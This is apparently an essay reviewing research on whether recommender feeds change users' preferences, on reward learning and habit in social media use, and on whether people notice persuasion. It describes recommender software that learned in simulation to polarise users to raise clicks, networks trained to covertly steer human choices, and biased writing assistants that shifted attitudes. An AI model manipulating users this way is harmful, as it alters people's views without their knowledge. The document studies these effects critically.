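Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) formalized this worry in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call user tampering "learnable" if software can influence a user's opinions and doing so would increase its expected reward. The software "exploits" user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations could not change opinions. Researchers can create that world in a simulation but not on a live platform, because they cannot train the software on people it is unable to influence.

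Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The software made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward for each click. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. An article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a greatly simplified version of research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

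With left-wing users, the software used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did not steer the centrist, since doing so would not have increased clicks. The same pattern appeared with users who were not in its training data.

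A much cruder program, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. In this simulation, then, the software gained very little extra engagement by polarising people. This is encouraging in one way, because avoiding the behaviour would have meant losing little engagement. It also means that a company could not count on a surprising jump in clicks to reveal tampering.

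### Tests with more realistic data

These early studies simulated users with a few lines of code. *SimUSER* (2025) instead used language models to play film viewers. When the recommender offered only action and horror films, the 50 simulated viewers came to rate those genres more highly, especially after 20 pages of recommendations. The study calls for further validation. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to repeated exposure, so they may be reproducing a known effect rather than providing new evidence for it.

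*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from about a million real purchases made by 2,191 Amazon customers over five years, and simulates what would happen if a recommender kept retraining on purchases it had influenced. In the simulation, individual customers bought a wider range of items, while customers as a whole concentrated on fewer popular ones. These results describe simulated purchases, not what customers want. According to the paper, most research of this kind relies on simulation because platforms restrict experiments and real studies tend to be short and hard to repeat.

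In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tested a way to get its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late. For a random tenth of users, the platform gave these videos a small boost in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the boost raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

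Luo and colleagues think that the software had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, and that it showed them more after the campaign provided new data. If so, these users already had the taste before the campaign. This is hard to prove from viewing records, because a taste created by the campaign would leave much the same trace. The result does show that software can work against its owner's stated aim without anyone planning it. Few users are likely to have guessed that their feed had changed because they had watched an actor tell them to go to sleep.

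None of these three studies measured whether a ranking system changed what real people wanted, and user tampering has so far been shown only with simulated users.

### A penalty for changing people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies estimate such changes before they release a new ranking system. A company would train a model on records of what it had shown people and what they chose. It would use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new system. It could then train the new system to maximise a total with three parts:

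total = E(current) + ν₁ × E(initial) + ν₂ × E(random)

Here E stands for how engaging the user's chosen items are, judged by three sets of preferences: those she has now, those she started with, and those she would have developed if the feed had shown her items at random. The company sets the weights ν₁ and ν₂. Suppose a feed has turned someone with no interest in conspiracy theories into a keen viewer of them. Those videos score high under her current preferences but low under her initial ones, so the system gains less from having converted her.

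The researchers tested this on simulated users, with equal weights for all three parts.

| Items judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Planning ahead, no penalty | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead got the most engagement, by drawing people towards items that would not have appealed to them initially. The short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement was nearly 30% lower than for the unpenalised system that planned ahead, and about 8% lower than for the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

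The researchers designed the simulation so that a system would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they trained the penalised system on the same measures they used to evaluate it. The table therefore shows that the penalty works as intended, but it does not show that the penalty would make anyone better off.

A real company also could not look up its users' true preferences. When the researchers used their learned model instead, the penalty still worked and the model ranked the systems in the right order. But it overestimated the total for one unpenalised system, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company using the method as a safety check might correctly pick the better of two feeds and still badly underestimate how harmful the other one was.

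### Which changes are acceptable

Suppose a man who has never cared about gardening sees a few videos about tomatoes in his feed, and a year later he has an allotment where he spends his weekends. Judged by his initial preferences, the feed has wasted his time. A system that gave those preferences too much weight would tend to keep users' interests as they were when they joined.

Comparing a user with someone who had watched a random feed allows for some change, which Carroll's team call a "natural" shift. But a random feed reflects whatever people upload, so it isn't neutral. If half the videos on a platform promoted gambling, the method would count a growing interest in gambling as natural. The researchers accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the method will sometimes penalize harmless ones. Krueger's team had already noted that nobody should want to prevent changes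 that come from good arguments or evidence.

A stricter rule would allow a system to act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of preferences the person might come to have. This idea comes from later work by Carroll. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always passes the test. It is unclear what doing nothing would mean for a feed, which has to put something first.

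Kanwal and Tran would accept that software influences people but limit how it does so. They would limit how much conflict it may create between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values, and how far the person, looking back, would reject what had happened. They have not tested these limits, and somebody would still have to decide how much conflict or regret is too much. The gardener's case would easily meet the second limit, but so might that of a gambler whose feed had taught him to approve of gambling. Asking people beforehand could rule out influence they would later approve of, since a year ago the gardener would have said that tomatoes bored him.

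## Studies of reward learning and habit

People adjust their behaviour to a feed while its algorithm adjusts to them. Someone whose holiday photo gets a lot of likes may post another one sooner. Psychologists call this reward learning, or adjusting behaviour according to the rewards it has brought. After opening the app on the sofa enough times, she may open it whenever she sits down there, whether or not she has enjoyed it lately. Opening the app has then become a habit, a behaviour that a familiar cue triggers largely regardless of its current reward or the person's goals.

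Reward learning and habit both matter for consent, because consent has to be voluntary. A person who posts to get likes has a goal, but it is less clear what goal a person has when she opens an app out of habit because she has just sat down.

### The learning rule

Most of this research uses one short formula:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between what a person got and what she expected. Suppose a woman expects 10 likes for a photo and receives 20, and her learning rate is 0.2. Her new expectation is 10 + 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 12. If her next photo also gets 20 likes, the error falls to 8 and her expectation rises to 13.6. If her learning rate were 0, her expectation would never change, and if it were 1, she would always expect the number of likes her last photo got.

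If every photo got 20 likes, her expectation would rise to 20 and the surprises would stop. If each photo instead had an even chance of getting 20 likes or none, her expectation would stay around 10, and every photo would surprise her by about 10 likes either way, however long she kept posting. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals rewarded after an unpredictable number of lever presses press quickly and keep pressing long after the rewards stop. One likely reason is that an animal used to many unrewarded presses takes longer to notice that the rewards have stopped.

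*Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, a 2026 theory paper, applies this idea to video feeds. Good videos turn up unpredictably among duller ones, and trying the next one takes only a swipe. According to the paper, such features should not be treated as addictive in isolation, and are likely to affect people most when they are tired, bored or upset.

Fishing also offers unpredictable rewards, but few people think anglers have lost control. The same learning rule would describe someone working out which local café makes the best soup. Evidence that people follow the rule on social media therefore shows that they respond to experience, but more evidence is needed to show that they can't help it.

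### Posting for likes

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people post as reward learning predicts. They analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the others used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

The model comes from research on rats pressing levers for food. Posting takes effort, which is a reason to wait, but waiting also delays the next likes, and that loss is greater when likes are plentiful. The model therefore predicts that people who learn from likes will post again sooner when their recent posts have received many.

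On Instagram, the gaps between posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. The learning model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posted at a steady pace and ignored likes, while the steady-pace model better described the other 30%.

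In records like these, something else may explain both the posting and the likes. A gardener may post more and get more likes in June because the roses are out. So Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment, in which 176 people could post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes, supposedly from other participants, in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes, which shows that likes can change how often people post, at least over a short session among strangers.

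A busker who plays longer when he is earning more behaves in much the same way, and he is acting voluntarily. But passers-by decide what he earns, whereas a platform's ranking system helps decide how many people see a post and so how many likes it can get. A platform could get someone to post more often, without her knowing why, by showing her posts to more people. The study did not test whether any platform does this, and, as Lindström and colleagues acknowledge, its results do not show that heavy users are addicted.

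### Adding habit to the model

People might also post out of habit, keeping their usual pace whatever the response. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, built a model that includes both reward learning and habit and fitted it to the records of 2,696 Twitter users.

The reward part of the model uses the learning rule to work out how many likes a person expects, and then divides a constant by that number to get the gap before the next post. The constant stands for how much effort posting costs her. The habit part ignores likes and applies the same rule to the gaps themselves, so that the habitual gap drifts towards whatever the person has been doing recently. The model then combines the two:

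average gap = habit weight × habitual gap + (1 − habit weight) × gap suggested by likes

If the effort constant is 120 for the woman whose expectation rose from 10 likes to 12, the gap suggested by likes falls from 12 hours to 10. If she habitually posts every 12 hours and her habit weight is 0.25, the model predicts an average gap of 10.5 hours. With a habit weight of 0.75, it predicts 11.5 hours, so the successful photo hardly changes how often she posts.

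Turner and colleagues compared seven models, including pure habit, pure reward learning and a fixed pace. A mixture of habit and reward learning best described both the initial 1,138 users and the 1,558 they had set aside to check the result. Frequent posters tended to have higher habit weights. People also posted again slightly sooner after a post that got more likes than their recent average, which a model of pure habit cannot explain. That effect was small, perhaps partly because many of these people had few likes to learn from. The typical user in the second group averaged about one like per post.

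The habit weight in this model measures how closely people stick to their recent pace of posting, whether they do so deliberately or without thinking. A florist who has decided to post one bouquet every morning would therefore get a high habit weight. The model also treats all posts as alike and assumes that the timing of a post does not affect its likes.

### Habitual posters' beliefs about themselves

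Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, followed 121 Facebook users for a week. Research assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m., so they knew which reactions had arrived before each person posted again. As a measure of how automatic their posting was, participants also rated the extent to which they posted "without thinking" or "before I realize I am doing so".

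People with weak posting habits posted again sooner when their last post had attracted more positive reactions. Among people with strong habits, the number of reactions made no detectable difference.

The habitual posters seemed unaware of this. They reported caring about other people's reactions at least as much as occasional posters did, and were at least as likely to say that positive feedback made them post more often. This explanation of their own behaviour was reasonable but wrong for that week.

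This bears directly on whether users can notice what influences them, but the evidence is weak. The study was small and short, and the difference between habitual and occasional posters disappeared when Anderson and Wood counted the reactions to a person's last five posts instead of the last one. They suggest this happened because few participants had posted often enough for the test to work.

Their other evidence comes from April 2007, when Facebook made friends' posts more prominent and added a prompt for users to write what they were doing. Anderson and Wood compared the month before with the month after for 5,319 people. People who had posted about once a week began posting more often, while daily posters posted less often at first and returned to their previous rate over the following months. Anderson and Wood (2021) had found a similar disruption after another Facebook redesign. They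 attribute the disruption to a redesign removing some of the cues that habits depend on, such as a time of day, a feeling of boredom or the layout of a page.

They also asked 243 more recent users how they would respond to a change like the one in 2007. Frequent posters expected to post sooner, the opposite of what frequent posters did in 2007. Because these were different people imagining a redesign, this is weaker evidence that users don't understand their own behavior than the week of observation.

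The two research teams do not entirely agree. Turner and colleagues found that frequent posters relied more on habit, but did not find that they learned more slowly from likes overall. In a version of the model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, however, frequent posters responded less to disappointing results. This would fit someone who keeps posting after a post does badly but still enjoys it when one does well.

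A habit can be voluntary. People brush their teeth without deliberating, and most would defend the practice. But habit weakens the argument that users who come back every day have agreed in practice, because they may not decide each time that the app is worth visiting. Habit may also matter a good deal for how much people use these apps, since the Hamilton Project (2026) estimates that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for about a third of social media use.

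### Differences between people

*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024) fitted a reward-learning model to Instagram records and found that adolescents had a higher learning rate than adults. If an adult's rate is 0.2 and a teenager's is 0.4, a photo that gets 20 likes instead of the expected 10 raises the adult's expectation to 12 and the teenager's to 14. A photo that gets fewer likes than expected also lowers the teenager's expectation more. In an experiment where people scrolled through memes and posted their own, adolescents' mood fell more than adults' when they received fewer likes.

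Turner and colleagues similarly found that younger Twitter users relied a little less on habit and more on likes. Women did too, though that result passed only the more lenient of two statistical tests. Turner and colleagues found no link between users' wellbeing and how they learned from likes.

A study of depression, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in July 2026, did find one. Mirea, Chen and colleagues, in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, examined more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users and asked whether people posted more on the day after their posts had done well. They used three groups:

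| Group | People | How the researchers identified depression |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts collected from Twitter | 6,046 | 1,045 had tweeted about having a diagnosis; the rest were a random sample |
| People recruited through Twitter advertisements | 601 | One question about the past four weeks |
| People recruited mainly through a crowdwork site | 1,089 | A standard questionnaire about symptoms |

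In all three groups, likes were more positively associated with the next day's posting among people with depression or more severe symptoms. This was unexpected, because laboratory studies have generally found that depressed people respond less to rewards.

The differences were very small. In the largest group, an increase of one standard deviation in likes went with an extra 0.013 standard deviations of posting in people who had reported a diagnosis. In the third group, however, days with more likes were followed on average by slightly fewer posts, and depression only made that drop smaller. Retweets, another form of approval, did not consistently show the same pattern.

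Mirea and colleagues cannot say whether depression makes approval from strangers more valuable or whether depending on that approval makes people more depressed. Either way, a difference of this size is no reason to doubt that a depressed adult can agree to use Twitter. The finding about adolescents is more relevant to competence, since the law already treats many of them as too young to consent to some things. But adolescents who learn quickly from likes may still be able to judge whether to seek them.

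### From posting to watching

Nearly all of this evidence is about people who post and the likes they get from others. But a feed mainly governs what people watch and read. Someone who watches videos for two hours without posting gets no likes, and their reward is whatever they get from the videos. Researchers can count likes, but they cannot tell from a platform's records how much someone enjoyed a video. Turner and colleagues suggest that their model could be applied to scrolling, but leave that for later work.

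Anderson's dissertation, *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, is one of the few studies to look at scrolling directly. In an experiment, 320 people scrolled through sets of tweets that varied in how interesting they were. Less habitual scrollers tended to linger on an especially interesting tweet, while habitual scrollers were relatively unaffected.

If this holds on real feeds, the time habitual scrollers spend on an item may be a poor sign of their interest, though platforms treat it as one. It would also weaken the common criticism that irresistible content keeps heavy users scrolling, since these users seemed to respond less to good content than other people did. If cues such as the phone and the sofa keep them scrolling, improving or worsening the ranking formula might not change their behaviour much.

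### Wanting and liking

Many people say they spend hours on apps they don't much enjoy. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish between liking and wanting, which may help explain this. Liking is the pleasure something gives, and wanting is the pull of that thing or of reminders of it. The two depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, stop seeking food, but they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths.

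According to Berridge and Robinson, addictive drugs make the wanting system increasingly sensitive while liking stays the same or declines. An addict can therefore crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. A person can want something in this sense without judging it worth having, so a strong and growing craving would be a good reason to question whether their use was voluntary.

Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, tested whether people who use TikTok show the gap between wanting and liking seen in addiction. In the study, 95 young adults repeatedly chose whether to make an effort in return for time on TikTok or Netflix. The researchers measured wanting by participants' general readiness to accept these offers, and liking by asking how much they enjoyed the result. Participants liked TikTok less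 than Netflix but wanted it about as much. They did show a gap, but it came from low liking rather than high wanting.

A second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. In one condition, the researchers spoiled the app by making it grey and silent. People who felt addicted were no more willing than the others to work for access to TikTok, and they were no worse at adjusting when the app was spoiled. They did like the normal version more. Gunschera and colleagues accept that these people's difficulties are real, but conclude that theories of drug addiction may be the wrong way to understand them.

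The results seriously challenge the claim that TikTok works on the brain like a drug, but they don't show that everyone is in control. The evidence that people wanted TikTok and Netflix equally was weak, because the data were only about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. People liked the grey, silent TikTok far less, but their general readiness to work for it did not fall, which could reflect habit or simply a willingness to get on with the task.

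In the experiments, people also faced a clear decision each time about whether to make a particular effort for a particular reward. A feed that starts the next video by itself removes that decision. Someone might choose sensibly whether to earn ten minutes of TikTok and still find it hard to stop when the time is up.

### Brain scans and "limbic capitalism"

The historian David Courtwright popularised the phrase "limbic capitalism" in his 2019 book *The Age of Addiction*. He uses it for industries that profit by encouraging excessive consumption and addiction. His examples include tobacco, gambling and digital apps. The nineteenth-century anatomist Paul Broca used "limbic", from the Latin *limbus* (border), for a ring of tissue bordering the brain stem. Later scientists used "limbic system" for a set of brain structures involved in emotion, memory and motivation, though they have never fully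 agreed on which ones belong to it.

Courtwright's phrase describes a way of doing business and does not depend on brain scans of feed users. People often cite such scans as evidence that feeds take away users' control. The European Commission has made a related claim, that TikTok's design puts users' brains on "autopilot".

The best-known brain scans come from a Chinese team led by Conghui Su. The team scanned TikTok users while they watched videos that the app had recommended to them personally and videos that it recommends to new users. The personalised videos produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, which is active when people daydream or think about themselves, and in the ventral tegmental area, which supplies dopamine to much of the brain. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* shows that the team's two papers from 2021 used the same 30 people,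 so together they are one small piece of evidence.

Each person watched both kinds of video, which strengthened the design by allowing comparisons within the same person. But personalised videos differ from general ones mainly because they are closer to what the viewer likes. The scans suggest that TikTok's recommendations matched viewers' tastes. A librarian who knew the participants well might have produced a similar result by choosing books for them.

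*Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior*, a 2022 study, also included brain scans of people watching clips that TikTok had chosen for them. Compared with rest, these clips activated areas that the researchers had linked to motivation in animals. Clips assembled at random activated similar areas, so much of the response may have come from watching any video.

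Other studies compare people who watch a lot of short videos with people who watch fewer. *Frequent short-video viewers show altered brain function* (Setionago, 2026) reports that young adults who watched for at least an hour a day had stronger communication between many brain systems than lighter viewers. PsyPost's *Active short video use linked to altered attention and brain connectivity* describes scans of 115 people at rest, in which more active users had a stronger connection between two brain regions. The larger sample helps, but these comparisons cannot show whether the videos changed people's brains or people with such brains watch more videos. People with an hour a day to spend on videos probably also differ from others in work, sleep and age.

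Setionago's *Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds* (2026) describes a study in which brain regions involved in self-control and monitoring became less active while people watched videos they preferred. This could mean that viewers find it harder to stop. It could also mean that they were absorbed, as people are by a good film.

Activity in the brain's reward system does not by itself show compulsion, though some writers infer one from the other. *Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'*, a 2025 review, describes high activity in the ventral tegmental area during personalised videos and adds that long-term activation there can induce problematic use. But the reward system also responds to food, money and music, and its activity is a sign that the brain has registered something as rewarding or surprising. To test for compulsion, researchers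 would need to see what happens when a person tries to stop, and scanning people while they watch videos does not show that. For the same reason, a normal scan would not prove that someone could stop watching.

### Software trained to steer people's choices

In the studies of likes and habit, researchers mostly watched people respond to rewards from other users. In work published in 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan asked how far software could steer people if it controlled the rewards itself. They trained one neural network to imitate people, using records of their choices, and a second to push the first network's choices in a particular direction. They then tried the second network on real people.

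In one experiment, people chose between two squares 100 times, and some choices earned a reward. Before each choice, software decided which squares, if any, would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 rounds, so neither was better overall. People still made about 70% of their choices in favor of the square the software was promoting, compared with 50% for an even split.

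The software did this mainly through timing. It let people find rewards on the promoted square. It tended to put the other square's rewards in rounds when it predicted that people would not choose that square, so they rarely saw those rewards.

In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. The software could change only the order of the shapes, and people made nearly a quarter more mistakes when it chose the order than when the order was random. In a third, people decided how much money to invest with a partner, and the software, playing the partner, decided how much to give back. One version learned to increase its own earnings and another to make the two players' earnings more equal. Each did this better than a partner that made random repayments.

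The first task shows that an accurate disclosure can leave out how people are being influenced. A notice that both squares would pay out equally often would have been true, but it would not have explained how the software was steering people. Nobody was forced to click on a square, so each choice was voluntary in the ordinary sense, but the software largely produced the overall pattern. A feed also works by deciding what people see and when.

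These experiments are only partly comparable to a content feed. Participants had no long-held attachment to either coloured square, and people may be much harder to steer on matters they care about. Participants also could not check the rewards elsewhere or ask a friend. The researchers gave the software a fixed target and a task simple enough for a network to imitate people well, whereas a feed handles millions of items and users who may leave at any moment. Even under conditions that favoured the software, people chose the non-target square about 30% of the time. The experiments measured people's choices but not whether they suspected that the rewards were being arranged.

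## Experiments on persuasion and whether people notice it

Other researchers have asked people whether they noticed an influence, and the results depend on what there was to notice. Suppose a man shops online for a mattress and buys the brand at the top of the list. He may notice the source of the influence (software ordered the list, or a company paid for the top spot), the bias (the list favours one brand), or the change in himself (the list made him think better of the brand).

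A user can notice one of these without the others. For example, he can learn the source from a label but still not know how much the list influenced him.

### What people know about their own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an attempt to influence people's opinions by scenting the clothes they were judging. The scent made no difference, but the position of the clothes did. In one version, 52 passers-by looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

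In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". When they later had to name a detergent, those who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Eight cues of this kind raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, for example that their mothers used Tide. When asked directly, about a third accepted that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports were unreliable. For some words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the researchers estimated had been influenced.

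People also reported influences that did not exist. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered their ratings, although it had not. Users could therefore be wrong when they say that an app changed their minds, as well as when they say it didn't.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that the pair on the right may have looked brighter to some people. If so, a shopper who said "I chose the brightest" would have been wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report.

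People can report what influenced their choices much more accurately when they choose between options by weighing their features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes or two films that varied on nine features, such as the size of a home or the quality of a plot. People then reported how much each feature had counted, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. People were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

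These results are compatible with the stockings experiment, because the home-hunters were trying to use size and traffic, while nobody choosing stockings was trying to use position. A feed user can probably say correctly that she likes clips with good jokes without knowing that she watched a particular one because it came first. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson doubted whether people know why they feel something, not whether they know what they feel. A user may know that she is angry but be wrong about the cause.

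### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People spotted the swap at once in only 13% of cases, and in at most 26% when those who mentioned it later were included. Some people justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

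Other experiments have found very different detection rates. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at the time and more than half afterwards. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 40.5% of swaps in a rating task. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. This may be because some people notice a swap but are too polite or unsure to say so.

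*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this idea by measuring people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which sometimes swapped the picture they had chosen for another. When the first swap happened, 24% objected, but 76% could identify it afterwards. Ten people never objected, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Most of them had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Pupils also widened at swaps that people hadn't objected to.

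The paper concludes that people in these experiments mostly notice the swap but don't report it. The evidence is better for the photographs than for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people saw black-and-white faces and later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, although their pupils had also widened when those swaps happened.

In a recent version, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot replies, as paid raters do when companies train language models. Wu swapped the chosen reply in 200 cases, and people reported 9% of the swaps. Many of the original preferences were probably weak, since participants agreed with earlier raters only 56% of the time. Wu argues that it makes no difference to the company whether a rater misses the swap or notices and says nothing, because it records the same answer either way.

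The same is true of a feed user who senses that something is wrong but keeps scrolling, though she has at least had a chance to object.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people develop a working theory of persuasion over their lives, which they called persuasion knowledge. It includes beliefs about what sellers want, which tactics they use and how to respond. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until she remembers that the assistant earns commission. She can then see the compliment as a sales technique and discount it.

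Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested this theory in experiments reported in 2000. People who played the part of a customer were less suspicious of a flattering shop assistant than onlookers were, unless the assistant's motive was obvious. Keeping up the conversation left the customers less attention for thinking about motives. The same should apply to people absorbed in a feed, who also see no salesperson whose behavior might make them suspicious. If they do become suspicious, they will probably suspect whoever made the video rather than the system that selected it.

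People also tend to think that others are more gullible than they are. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983, after small, informal experiments. In one, he asked 33 graduate students how a campaign theme had affected New York voters in general and how it would have affected them personally. They tended to think it had affected the other voters more. In 2000, Bryant Paul, Michael Salwen and Michel Dupagne reviewed 32 studies and confirmed that people generally answer this way.

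Such answers could be correct, since students may be harder to persuade than the average voter. Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton tested this in 2008 by having students read conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana. The students estimated quite accurately how much such material would change their classmates' opinions, but underestimated how much it had changed their own. They misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones. People may fail to notice that their opinion has changed because they need an accurate memory of what they used to think, and the new opinion interferes with that memory.

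### Search rankings

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on selection in 2015. They gave undecided voters a mock search engine and up to 15 minutes to research two candidates. In the early experiments, Americans read about the 2010 Australian election, which few of them knew much about. Everyone could reach the same 30 web pages, but one group saw pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the second, and a control group saw a mixture. The five experiments had 4,556 participants, including voters in India during the 2014 general election.

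Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. They were measuring growth in the number of people supporting the favoured candidate:

shift = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

If 50 out of 100 people support a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%, although only ten people switched to the candidate. The effect was smaller in India, where voters already knew the candidates.

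About a quarter of participants in the first experiment showed signs of noticing the bias. In the third, the researchers disguised the bias by placing a page favouring the other candidate near the top of the results, and nobody showed signs of noticing it. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, the researchers asked whether anything about the results had bothered them and counted only those who then mentioned bias. This would have missed anyone who noticed the bias but did not mind it. In the large fourth experiment, people who noticed the bias shifted towards the favoured candidate at least as much as those who did not. Some may have taken the bias as a sign that the favoured candidate was better.

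The team repeated the experiment in 2017 with David Lazer and Christo Wilson and found a shift of 39%, close to the earlier 37%. A warning about biased rankings reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. People who saw a warning spent more time on lower-ranked pages.

Tim Draws and colleagues got a different result in 2021. They gave people a balanced set of pages on debated topics and varied only the order, which made no detectable difference to attitudes. People did seem to move towards the view expressed in most of the pages they opened. If so, ranking affects attitudes by changing what people read, and it may have little effect when they still read both sides.

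### Displayed ratings

Many platforms show a prediction next to each item, such as the number of stars a user will probably give a film. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and three co-authors tested whether this prediction changes the user's own rating. People watched a television programme and saw a rating supposedly predicted for them, which the researchers had set high for some and low for others. Those who saw the high rating rated the programme more highly. In another experiment, which used jokes, larger distortions moved people's ratings further. The effect was weaker when people had reason to think the system was unreliable.

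Dan Cosley and colleagues had found something similar in 2003, when users of the film site MovieLens rated films again after seeing predictions that were accurate, too high or too low. Users shown distorted predictions were less satisfied with the system, so some may have sensed that something was wrong even as their ratings moved. Adomavicius's team later found that people were also willing to pay more for songs that the researchers had randomly given more stars.

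Viewers in these experiments could see the source of the influence, but they couldn't notice its effect because they had no way of knowing what rating they would have given without the number on the screen. The effect is easier to notice when people give their own answer first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw the answer of a biased AI system. They changed their answers in 32.7% of the cases where it disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. They would almost certainly have noticed the change, since they were asked whether they wanted to make it. Users of a feed are almost never asked what they think before they see an item.

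### Writing assistants

The most detailed recent evidence on whether people notice influence comes from studies of software that writes content instead of selecting it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays. Some of them used an assistant that suggested how to continue, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

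In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some had an AI assistant that suggested about 24 words at a time as they typed, and they could accept a suggestion by pressing a key. Afterwards, on a five-point scale, their views were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who had written alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect.

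The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. People with the assistant moved towards its position, and those without it did not change their opinions.

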